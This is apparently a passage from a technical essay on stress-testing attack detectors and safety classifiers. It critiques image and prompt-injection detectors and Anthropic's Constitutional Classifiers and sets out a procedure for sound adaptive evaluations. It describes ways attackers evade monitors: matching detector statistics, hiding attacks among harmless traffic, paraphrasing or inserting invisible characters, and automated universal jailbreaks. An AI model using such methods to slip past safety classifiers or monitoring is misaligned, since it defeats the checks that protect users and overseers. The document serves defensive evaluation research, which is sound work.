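Here φ stands for the parameters of the detector g, and δ for the attacker's change to an image x. L is large when the detector accepts an attacked image. The attacker picks the change that makes L as large as possible, and the designer picks the parameters that keep this worst case as small as possible. In the full version, the attacker must also fool the classifier. Nobody can solve either problem exactly, so training alternates between attacking the current detector and updating it on the resulting images, mixed with normal ones.

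Suppose that an attack leaves two traces, A and B, and that the attacker can hide either trace but not both:

| The detector checks | Attack that hides A | Attack that hides B |
|---|---|---|
| A | missed | caught |
| B | caught | missed |
| A and B | caught | caught |

If a detector is retrained only on the latest attacks, it can cycle indefinitely between statistics. When attackers hide statistic A, the detector learns to check statistic B instead, and when they hide B, it goes back to A. Training on both kinds of attack ends the cycle. But if the attacker can hide A and B at the same time, retraining can't help, because the detector has no signal left to learn.

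### Twenty-five rounds of retraining

Hosseini and colleagues tried to repair the noise-based detector that their mimicry attack had evaded. They trained a new detector on mimicry images, then attacked it with an objective that gave a weight of 0.25 to mimicry and 0.75 to fooling the new detector. They retrained the detector for 25 rounds, each with 1,000 normal images and 1,000 new attack images aimed at the latest version, and then attacked the finished detector. The table shows detection at a 5% false positive rate.

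| Detector's training | Mimicry images caught | Images from a new attack on this detector caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry images | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of new attacks | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The final detector failed against a new attack, flagging a smaller share of attack images than of normal ones. The attack also fooled the classifier every time. A tester who had kept using the old mimicry images would have seen only the results in the middle column and reported steady progress.

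Hosseini and colleagues conclude that an attacker can always find images that evade both the classifier and any detector of this kind. That claim is too strong, because they tested only one small detector on one classifier, but there is good reason to expect the same result elsewhere. The detector's only inputs are the classifier's ten logits for the image and the average of each logit under noise. An attacker who controls 3,072 colour values has to make only 20 numbers look normal, and so can hide most traces of the attack.

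### A detector that sees the whole image

Each detector in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* is a full-sized image network that examines the image itself and labels it as normal or attacked, while the classifier stays unchanged. The designers first trained six detectors on images from ordinary PGD, and the detectors then recognised such images perfectly. The designers then retrained them on images from the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues, generating new images as the detectors changed.

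The table shows joint success at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over the six detectors. Each pixel could change by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit.

| Images | Orthogonal attack, before | Selective attack, before | Orthogonal attack, after | Selective attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 85% | 1% | 2% |
| House numbers | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 classes of ImageNet | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

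These are among the best results reported for any detector against adaptive attacks. The finished detectors were tested on new attack images, but these came from the same family of attacks used in training. The detectors may therefore have learned to recognise that family's side effects, as earlier detectors did with simpler attacks.

The attacks in the final test also seem to have been too weak. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 16/255 can also change it by less, so a higher limit can't make the best possible attack weaker. Yet the attacks generally succeeded less often as the limit rose. The orthogonal attack succeeded at most 5% of the time against any detector at 16/255, but up to 17% of the time at other limits, so it was probably missing images that would have worked.

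The attack may have failed because its step size was too large. The designers report a step size of 0.03 for their attacks, almost half the largest permitted change of about 0.063. If the final test used that setting, the attack could easily have skipped over smaller changes that would have worked. The attack's loss also stopped improving after a few steps, as it would if the attack itself were flawed, but the designers took this as evidence of the detector's resistance.

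Tramèr's construction, which turns a robust detector into a robust classifier at half the distance, gives another reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, one of the retrained detectors was paired with a classifier with 94% accuracy and let through 0% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. If these results hold, the combined system is robust on at least 89% of images at 16/255, which implies a classifier that is robust on 89% at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's 2021 comparison reached only 79%, and at a smaller distance of 4/255. The detectors may be a real advance, but showing that would require testing them against a stronger and different attack.

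### Training a toxicity classifier on altered posts

The same remedy exists for text. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) collected about 940,000 altered posts by running 25 variants of existing attacks on three toxicity classifiers. Many of the posts were useless because the attack had removed the insult or left nonsense. Automatic filters cut the collection to about 265,000. Human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of the remaining posts to be toxic, compared with 89% before filtering.

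The researchers then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with and without the altered posts. They also collected harmless posts that attacks had altered to cause false alarms.

| Training data | Altered toxic posts missed | Altered harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| With altered toxic posts | 14.6% | 75.1% |
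| With altered toxic and harmless posts, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% |

After training on altered toxic posts, the classifier flagged 85% of the altered toxic posts, but also 75% of the altered harmless ones. Much of what it had learned was to flag altered text, so the first column of results overstates the gain in robustness. Its average accuracy on the two groups was 55%, where flagging everything would score 50%. Adding altered harmless posts to the training data raised the average to 65%.

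These harmless posts are unusually hard because another classifier had already flagged every one of them by mistake. The extra training hardly changed performance on ordinary comments. An operator whose harmless traffic includes few altered posts might therefore accept the tradeoff.

Zhu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to "unseen attacks". The test posts were new to the classifier, but the same 25 attack variants had produced both the training and test posts. The researchers report no new attack on the retrained classifier, so the 14.6% is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts to it. The starting figure of 75% may also be unusually high. One of the classifiers used to create the posts was a DistilBERT model trained on the same comments, so many of the test posts were optimised against a near copy of the classifier under test.

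A second classifier, detoxify, went from missing 54% of altered toxic posts to missing 23%. Its false-alarm rate on altered harmless posts rose from 1.6% to 23.0%, then fell to 4.0% with balanced training. The three false-alarm rates correspond to whole numbers of posts out of 126, so they probably come from a much smaller test than the DistilBERT figures.

### Judging an instruction in context

The prompt-injection filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked score a text without using the user's request. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives the detector that request as well. The system checks each sentence before the assistant reads it and deletes those it classifies as malicious.

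The detector describes each sentence with two lists of 1,024 numbers. One list encodes the sentence alone. The other measures the difference the sentence makes to everything around it:

φ(request and full text) − φ(request and text without the sentence)

where φ is a fixed network that turns text into numbers. A small trained network converts the two lists into a probability that the sentence is malicious, and the system deletes the sentence if this is above 0.5.

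To harden the detector, Liu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the malicious instructions in the training data in seven styles. They then trained the detector to minimise

α × (loss on paraphrased attacks) + (1 − α) × (loss on the original data)

The table gives results with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. AgentDojo is the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, and AgentDyn is a harder one with longer tasks and unfamiliar tools. The rows with paraphrases are averages over three training runs.

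| Benchmark and detector | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| AgentDojo, no paraphrases | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| AgentDojo, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| AgentDojo, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, none | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| AgentDyn, no paraphrases | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
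| AgentDyn, α = 0.01 | 26.1% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| AgentDyn, α = 0.05 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Liu and colleagues call the loss of usefulness from reaching 0% on AgentDojo "modest", but the assistant completes over a quarter fewer tasks than with the unhardened detector. With the same setting on AgentDyn, the assistant can do almost nothing, so few successful attacks are to be expected. The loss also depends on the kind of task. Training on paraphrases reduced attacks on banking and office-messaging tasks with little or no loss of usefulness, but on software-development tasks it made the assistant much less useful and reduced attacks only slightly.

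The hardened detectors faced new adaptive attacks. For each attack goal, a language model rewrote the planted instruction over six rounds, learning after each attempt whether it had worked. The model never saw the detector's score or parameters.

This was a weak attacker, though. With no detector, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one on both benchmarks, even though an adaptive attacker could have used the fixed text. The attacker also had only six rounds, far fewer than a typical successful attack on a filter needed in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Their attacks got past PIGuard much more often than the 26.7% here, although with a different assistant. The adaptive success rates in the table are therefore better read as minimums.

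The context helped mainly by preventing false alarms. When Liu and colleagues removed the user's request from the detector's input, the share of tasks completed on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to 28.3%. When they removed the surrounding text instead, it fell to 16.7%. Neither change made adaptive attacks more successful. The system can delete only whole sentences, so an attacker could try to put an instruction inside a sentence that the task needs.

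They also tried a version closer to the minimax game, in which a gradient step directly alters the lists of numbers that represent a malicious sentence. The altered lists need not correspond to any possible text, yet training on them produced almost the same trade-off as training on paraphrases. The researchers suggest that certified defences from image research might therefore work here. That is optimistic, because such guarantees cover little when an attacker can rewrite the whole text.

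### Testing a batch

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose that three harmless prompts have harm scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and three new prompts have 0.40, 0.45 and 0.49. A detector with a threshold of 0.50 accepts all six, but the new prompts have the three highest scores. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, so if all six prompts came from the same source, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

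In a *permutation test*, the defender combines incoming inputs with a reference set, shuffles them into two groups many times, and calculates the difference between the groups each time. The defender raises an alarm if the real difference between the incoming inputs and the reference set exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled differences. The false alarm rate is then about 5%, as long as harmless traffic keeps resembling the reference set.

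For images, the usual measure of difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are reference images, y and y′ are images from the new batch, and k is a similarity score that is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. Defenders normally compare the network's internal features instead of raw pixels.

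In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) found that an existing MMD detector caught every batch from three standard attacks when it had 30 to 50 attack images to work with.

### Moving the whole batch

Kaya and colleagues then designed the *Statistical Indistinguishability Attack* (SIA), which alters 250 images at once. It minimises

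γ × (sum over the network's layers of the MMD between attack images and normal images) + (classifier's loss on the attacker's chosen labels)

The normal images come from the attacker's target classes. The weight γ balances evading the detector against fooling the classifier. Since MMD is differentiable, PGD can optimise the whole objective.

Copying one harmless image at a time had evaded detectors that judge single images, but when Kaya and colleagues used this approach to create batches of 100, MMD tests still flagged more than 60% of the batches at most layers. Each image was close to some normal image, but together the images were less varied than a normal batch.

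An attack that matched the distribution only at the fifth layer cut detection there to 3%, but a test on the fourteenth layer still caught every batch, so the attack had to target every layer. With the weight γ set to 32, the attack on every layer fooled the classifier 97% of the time, and tests at any one layer caught at most 3% of batches of 100. The table shows how γ affected the attack when the existing MMD detector tested batches of 300.

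| Weight γ | Images that fool the classifier | Batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

At γ = 32, the detector flags about 5% of attack batches, which is the rate expected from false alarms on normal batches. Larger batches help the defender. The same detector caught 78% of batches when it had 1,000 attack images for the test and another 1,000 for tuning. But by the time a defender has let in 2,000 attack images, the attacker may already have done most of the damage.

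The attack also worked on detectors that classify one image at a time, although it did not target them. To catch 95% of the attack images, four published detectors would also have had to flag 88% to 95% of normal images.

A more robust classifier made the attack harder. When the classifier had undergone adversarial training, SIA fooled it only 42% of the time with a pixel limit of 0.03, and the detector flagged 37% of batches of 300. Raising the limit to 0.07 increased the attack's success rate to 82% and the share of batches flagged to 46%.

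*USAD* proposes a better test for small batches. In its experiments, an MMD test caught 91% of attack batches of 100 images but 59% of batches of 20. The paper argues that MMD mostly detects a shift in the average and misses changes in spread. It adds two statistics that measure how widely the images' features are spread and how the features vary when the defender adds noise. It reports nearly perfect detection with batches of ten, for attacks that change each pixel by at most 4/255.

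They also report that USAD withstands an adaptive attack, but that attack penalised the statistic with a single fixed weight. A tester who had tried SIA only at γ = 1 would have missed the more successful attack at γ = 32. The two studies' weights aren't on the same scale, but searching over weights would be a fairer test of both. An attacker could also try adding USAD's two statistics to SIA's objective.

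### Hiding among harmless inputs

Much of this evidence rests on the assumption that a batch contains either only attacks or only normal inputs. A real attacker can send a few attacks among other people's harmless traffic, and then doesn't need to match any distribution.

Suppose that 10% of harmless prompts score above 0.4 and that every attack prompt scores between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the blocking threshold. A monitor checks 200 prompts at a time and raises an alarm if 28 or more score above 0.4.

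| Attacks among 200 prompts | Expected number above 0.4 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 4% |
| 2 | 21.8 | 9% |
| 5 | 24.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 29.0 | 63% |
| 20 | 38.0 | over 99% |

An attacker who sends 20 attacks at once will almost certainly set off the alarm, but spreading them over ten windows sets off only about one alarm in the ten windows, which is hard to distinguish from the usual rate of false alarms.

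Leong's monitor for prompts has the same weakness. Two attacks among 200 prompts can widen the gap it measures between recent scores and the stored reference by at most one percentage point. *USAD* tests batches that mix attacks with normal inputs, but only down to 20% attacks.

A longer window helps detect a smaller share of attacks, but the required length grows quickly as the share falls. The signal shrinks in proportion to the share, while random variation shrinks only with the square root of the window's length. Detecting a 1% share as reliably as a 5% share therefore takes a window 25 times as long, or 5,000 prompts instead of 200. Most of the attacks may have done their damage before the window fills.

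Longer windows also make the monitor more sensitive to harmless changes. If attacks make up 1% of traffic in the example, the share of scores above 0.4 rises from 10% to 10.9%. A new group of users, a school holiday or a news event could easily have the same effect. Because an alarm shows only that the traffic has changed, and doesn't identify the cause or the prompts responsible, it is more useful for prompting an investigation than for deciding what to block.

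### More statistics, or secret ones

Combining statistics can force the attacker to do more work. SIA had to match every layer because matching one left traces in others, but this made each step only about 30% to 40% slower than ordinary PGD. Kaya and colleagues also tried two standard ways of pooling the results from all layers into one test, and neither did better than the best single layer.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If a system runs 17 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, and flags an input that fails any of them, it will flag 58% of harmless inputs. To compensate, the operator has to loosen every threshold, which lets the attacker shift each statistic further without being flagged. Combinations look more promising when the parts fail in different ways. The best example so far is Nasr and colleagues' pairing of PIGuard with a specially trained assistant,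 though most adaptive attacks still succeeded against it.

Secrecy can help, depending on what the defender keeps secret. When Kaya and colleagues built their attack on a substitute network with the same architecture as the real one, only 46% of the images fooled the real classifier. The best layer's test flagged 84% of batches of 100 images, compared with 3% when the attacker had the real network. However, the defender would have to know in advance which layer to watch, because the average across layers was only 20%. For ordinary PGD images that fooled the classifier about as often, the average was 82%.

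Keeping the choice of test secret gave no protection. Kaya and colleagues took images that SIA had optimised against MMD and ran a different test on them, which trains a new classifier to separate the batch from normal images and checks whether it beats chance. This second test flagged at most 6% of batches of 300 images, while the MMD test flagged 7%. The attack had made the network's features look normal, so a new test on the same features had little difference to detect.

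## How should a stress test be designed before its result is relied on?

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack could have succeeded. Attacks in past tests have often failed for reasons other than the defence, such as a badly chosen penalty weight, too few steps or an attacking model that refused the task. The procedure below is meant to rule out those causes. Its first three steps are decisions made before any attack, because a tester who makes them after seeing the results can make almost any defence look good.

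### Step 1: State the claim, the attacker's access and the budget

"This classifier is robust" is too vague to test. A developer might instead claim the following about a chatbot with a safety classifier:

- The classifier flags at most 0.1% of harmless requests.
- The attacker knows how the classifier works but sees only the chatbot's replies.
- The attacker can send 10,000 queries for each harmful request.
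- The attacker gets a usable answer to fewer than 5% of harmful requests.

A test can show that this claim is false. The claim should state the attack budget, because more attempts usually produce more successes. Testers should fix that budget in advance so that nobody stops early when the results look good.

The claim also needs a definition of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automatic judges, which encode different definitions of a successful jailbreak. Definitions of a "universal jailbreak", meaning one method that works on many requests, also vary. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases its main claim about Anthropic's classifiers on whether one attack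 could get detailed answers to all eight test questions. An attack that got seven of the eight would pass the 75% mark but would not contradict that claim.

Developers should also list what the defence is supposed to stop. Anthropic, for example, lists the harms that the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model are and are not designed to prevent. Without such a list, a developer can dismiss an embarrassing attack that succeeds as out of scope, and an attacker can claim a breakthrough for getting an answer that the developer never meant to block.

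### Step 2: List every statistic and freeze the system

The tester needs a list of every score or rule that can block an input, including account limits and what happens when a score is missing. Suppose a low-compute classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious inputs to a better one. An attack that scores low on the first classifier can get through without ever reaching the second. A tester who sends attacks straight to the second classifier will miss this weakness.

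For the same reason, the test should use the complete running system. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier worked.

The defence must stay the same until the test ends. If its designers fix each weakness as it appears, 50 failed attacks may have been run against 50 different systems. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies update many closed models without announcing it, so an outside tester may not know which version they attacked. If the designers repair the system after the test, it should be tested again with new attacks.

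Small differences in set-up can also change the result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the same gradient-guided attack on the same open model under several reasonable configurations, varying details such as the conversation format and the model's numerical precision. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, but only 47% of the time when they left out the model's standing instructions. Two teams could therefore get different results from the same attack, and each might credit its own defence for the difference.

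### Step 3: Set the threshold on separate harmless data

The tester should split the harmless data in two, set the threshold on one part, and measure the false positive rate on the other. The threshold then stays fixed for every attack.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set the threshold for each of nine detectors of AI-written text at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of the human-written documents, aiming for 1% false positives. On the other half, the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% of documents in one collection and 0.9% in another. This check rules out a badly fitted threshold as the cause of any later jump in false positives. An evaluator who resets the threshold after each attack would never see such a jump, because resetting it restores the chosen rate.

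Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless inputs produce one false alarm on average, so the tester can hardly tell 0.05% from 0.2%. With 100,000 inputs, those two rates would produce 50 and 200 false alarms on average.

### Step 4: Run attacks of rising strength

A tester can work through the attacks in this order:

1. Submit harmful inputs unmodified, to find out what the system misses without any attack.
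2. Run published attacks as they are.
3. Adapt an attack to the protected model while ignoring the detector.
4. Run statistic-preserving attacks against every statistic on the list, using several methods, since alternating steps, rejection and matching fail in different situations.
5. Repeat these attacks with more access, such as scores or gradients, even if real attackers wouldn't have it.
6. Give skilled people time, feedback and a reason to try hard.

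Running the attacks from weakest to strongest helps check the attacks themselves, because the success rate shouldn't fall as they get stronger. If it does, the tester should repair the later attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence. An operator can also use the ordered results to estimate how much skill it takes to break the system.

From the third stage on, the attacker should be able to learn from each response. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacking model saw each response and could change its approach over 15 rounds, while the defending model treated every message as a new conversation. In the first round alone, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Over all 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time, depending on the defending model.

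A test that stopped after the first round would have missed nearly all of these successes. However, the rise doesn't show how much the feedback helped the attackers. If an attempt made without feedback succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 15 independent attempts will succeed about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). That is within the range the benchmark found, so repetition alone could explain much of the increase. To separate the two effects, a tester can give a second attacker the same number of attempts without showing it the responses.

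Human attackers come last in the test because they are expensive, but they may still be necessary for text. Rando and colleagues argue that automated attacks on image classifiers reliably beat people because the attacker can follow the gradient of a precise objective. Harm in a chatbot's answer has no precise formula, and words don't change in small steps. In 2025, people still found better attacks than automated methods did, often using invented personas or gradual persuasion that an optimiser would struggle to discover.

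A failed attack on a language model is limited evidence that the model is robust, because nobody knows how far the best attack found is from the best attack possible. With an image classifier, a tester can run a method with a good record and check whether it has converged. Even a careful test of a language model gives only a lower bound on what attackers can do.

### Step 5: Check that the attacks work

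Two checks can reveal a broken attack. The first is to remove the detector and run the attack again. If the attack still fails, the detector didn't cause the failure. The second is to relax the limits on the attacker, for example by allowing more queries, allowing larger changes or loosening the detector's threshold. The attack should then succeed more often, and its success rate should approach the rate without a detector as the threshold becomes too loose to block anything.

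Here are three attacks with invented joint success rates:

| Attack | Detector removed | Normal threshold | Very loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4% | 90% |
| B | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| C | 95% | 4% | 4% |

All three attacks succeed 4% of the time against the real system, but only A's result is good evidence that the detector works. B rarely reaches its goal even with no defense in place. C can fool the protected model but does no better when the detector is weakened almost to nothing, so the part of the attack that deals with the detector is probably faulty. For example, its penalty may be so heavy that it outweighs the attack's goal.

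The third check is whether an attack that evades the filter still does harm. Some attacks evade a filter by becoming too weak to matter, as one method of poisoning training data did. Jailbreaks can likewise make a model's answers less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, difficult science questions in two disguised forms that attackers had used against an older classifier system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. A tester who counted any answer as a success would rate the two attacks equally, although the first left the model much more useful.

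An automatic judge can do most of this checking, but it should be independent of the defence. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the judge as a filter and rejects everything the judge calls unsafe. The measured attack success rate is then zero by definition, even if the judge misses half of all harmful answers. A judge that resembles the filter creates a milder version of this problem. People should therefore read a sample of the answers, including some that the judge called harmless.

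### Step 6: Count joint successes and altered harmless inputs

The main result should be the joint success rate at the false positive rate from step 3. AUROC can only supplement the success rate, because the two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose ten human-written texts score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and a detector flags anything above 10. Three AI-written texts score 12 and two score 2.5. The detector flags three of the five, and its AUROC is 0.68. After someone paraphrases the AI texts, all five score 9.5. Each now outscores nine of the ten human texts, so AUROC rises to 0.90, but the detector flags none of them.

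Shill and Nandi found this pattern in real detectors. Paraphrasing AI-written text raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. For Binoculars, the best-known of them, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%.

Their main concern was that evaluators usually alter only the AI-written text and compare it with untouched human writing. Honest writers also run grammar checkers, change formatting and paste in text that contains invisible characters. Shill and Nandi therefore applied every alteration to both kinds of text. Here is what happened to one simple detector, which measures how probable a text is to a language model, after they inserted invisible characters:

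| Texts compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original human and original AI | 0.752 |
| Original human and altered AI | 0.996 |
| Altered human and altered AI | 0.576 |

The detector looks nearly perfect after the alteration in the middle row because it had started to react to the invisible characters. At the threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, it flagged 98% of altered ones. Across both collections, 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration showed a rise in AUROC when only the AI text was altered. None showed a statistically significant rise when the human text was altered too.

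The 98% false-positive rate applies to human texts that contain invisible characters, so an operator would need to know how common such texts are to predict the number of false accusations. The problem is easy to fix, since the rate fell back to 1% when Shill and Nandi removed the characters before scoring. Replacing words with synonyms was a more serious attack because no clean-up step could reverse it. It cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%.

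Safety classifiers need the same test. For example, Zhu and colleagues retrained a toxicity classifier on altered toxic posts, and it also flagged most of the altered harmless posts.

When a test includes several attacks, an input counts as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose that three attacks succeed on 20%, 25% and 30% of the same harmful requests. The share that falls to at least one attack depends on the overlap:

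| Overlap between the attacks | Requests broken by at least one |
|---|---|
| The strongest attack breaks everything the others break | 30% |
| The attacks succeed independently | 58% |
| No request falls to more than one attack | 75% |

A real attacker can try all three attacks, so the true figure is the share of requests that at least one of them breaks. The average of the three rates, 25%, is always below that share, and even the best attack's 30% could be less than half of it. To calculate the share, testers need to record which requests each attack broke.

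Different attackers' successes can overlap little in practice. In the multi-round benchmark, pooling the attacks from three language models produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best model alone, where the maximum possible was 3 times. Different defending models also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The overall rates would badly mislead an operator whose product resembles that scenario.

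### Step 7: State the uncertainty

Suppose that an attack fails in all 50 trials. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so 5.8% is the 95% upper limit on the success rate. More trials lower the limit:

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

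These limits apply only to the attack in the test, on requests like those in the test. A different attack might succeed every time.

Success rates near 50% are less certain than many readers expect. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 successes in 150 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Common collections of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items, and some evaluations use as few as 40. With 20 successes in 40 trials, the interval is 34% to 66%, so a test that small could distinguish two defences only if they differed greatly.

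The tester can work out the required result beforehand. To support the claim in step 1, that attackers succeed on fewer than 5% of requests, a test on 500 requests can have at most 16 successful attacks, an observed rate of 3.2%. An observed rate of 4.8% would not be enough, because it could easily come from a system whose true rate is above 5%.

Testers also have to distinguish success on one attempt from success over many. Beyer and colleagues list mixing single-trial and many-trial results as a common fault in this research. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

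That calculation holds only if every request has the same 1% chance of getting through on each attempt. A 1% average could also mean that one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, in which case 100 attempts at each request would still get only 1% of them through. Trying each request once can't distinguish these two systems, although the second is far safer against a persistent attacker. The tester therefore has to try the same requests repeatedly and report the share that get through at least once within the full attempt budget.

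### A real claim: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers that Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

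Anthropic offered people up to $35,000 for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer succeeded if an automatic marking scheme gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such vulnerability, and no attack succeeded on all eight questions.

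Several parts of this test follow the procedure well. The claim has a defined subject, a measure of success and a known amount of effort. The testers had to defeat both Claude's training and the classifiers, so the test measured joint success. They also had to obtain useful detail, which excludes attacks that get past the classifiers only by ruining the answer. The testers were people who could adapt their attacks, had a financial incentive and received practice questions with marking schemes.

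The definition of "universal" is less consistent. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, states that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak", which is true if the attack must answer all eight target questions. But Cunningham and colleagues also define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions. By that definition, the testers appear to have found one, because the single high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight.

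The false positive rate looks very low, since the system would have refused only 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic, and some of those were presumably harmful. But an average over all traffic can hide a high rate for particular users. If one query in 1,000 concerned advanced biology and the system refused half of those, the overall rate would also be 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Measuring the false positive rate for biologists and chemists would show how much this matters.

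The evidence that the new system is more robust than earlier ones is weaker than it looks. The table shows results from four rounds of testing, with intervals calculated from the counts by assuming that attempts are independent.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) |
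| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) |
| Probe and classifier (the new system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) |

The last result may not show an improvement, although Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the strongest robustness of the four. If the new system were as vulnerable as the one in the third row, 198,000 attempts would produce one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time, and about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the previous generation. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but testers build on their earlier work, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The rounds also differed in their questions, rewards and underlying models. Anthropic itself now recommends reporting statistical uncertainty in safety evaluations, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

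The test also doesn't adequately measure what an attacker could do with several jailbreaks. An attacker who needs several answers can use a different jailbreak for each. The paper counts how many questions each jailbreak got the model to answer, but not how many of the eight it answered under at least one jailbreak. The reward scheme paid less for jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions, so testers had little reason to collect them.

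Cunningham and colleagues don't report rerunning failed attacks without the classifiers or with a looser threshold. Earlier rounds of similar programmes partly make up for this by showing that this kind of test can expose a weak system. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the previous generation, four of which could be used to get answers to all eight questions.

The largest gap is in the range of attacks, because the paper reports no automated adaptive attack on the final system. This matters because, according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Besides the human test, the paper reports results on a fixed set of about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier human attacks. The classifier weights in that comparison were also chosen on the test data, although equal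 weights did nearly as well for the main combination.

Later automated attacks confirmed the concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that its automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers would have met the bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic verified this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), an automated attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier, with less than a 5% loss of capability. The institute's attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans, and Anthropic has since added countermeasures. The January claim about what human testers achieved is still accurate, but it doesn't extend to a well-resourced attacker with automated tools.

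The publication doesn't establish whether the system stayed frozen throughout the human test, or whether the threshold was the same as in the month of real traffic. It also doesn't give the number of testers or their experience, so the 1,736 hours could be the work of a few experts or many beginners.

In June 2026, after the January test, Anthropic also added a layer in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. This layer may catch attackers who got past the earlier ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. Because the layer was compared with another classifier, the 78% figure does not account for harm that both miss.

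Anthropic again reported that thousands of hours of internal and outside testing had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, a newer model. *AI Security Leaderboard* found none either, using its own definition. But Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would cause many false positives. A classifier that strict could pass a stress test on biology without being good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

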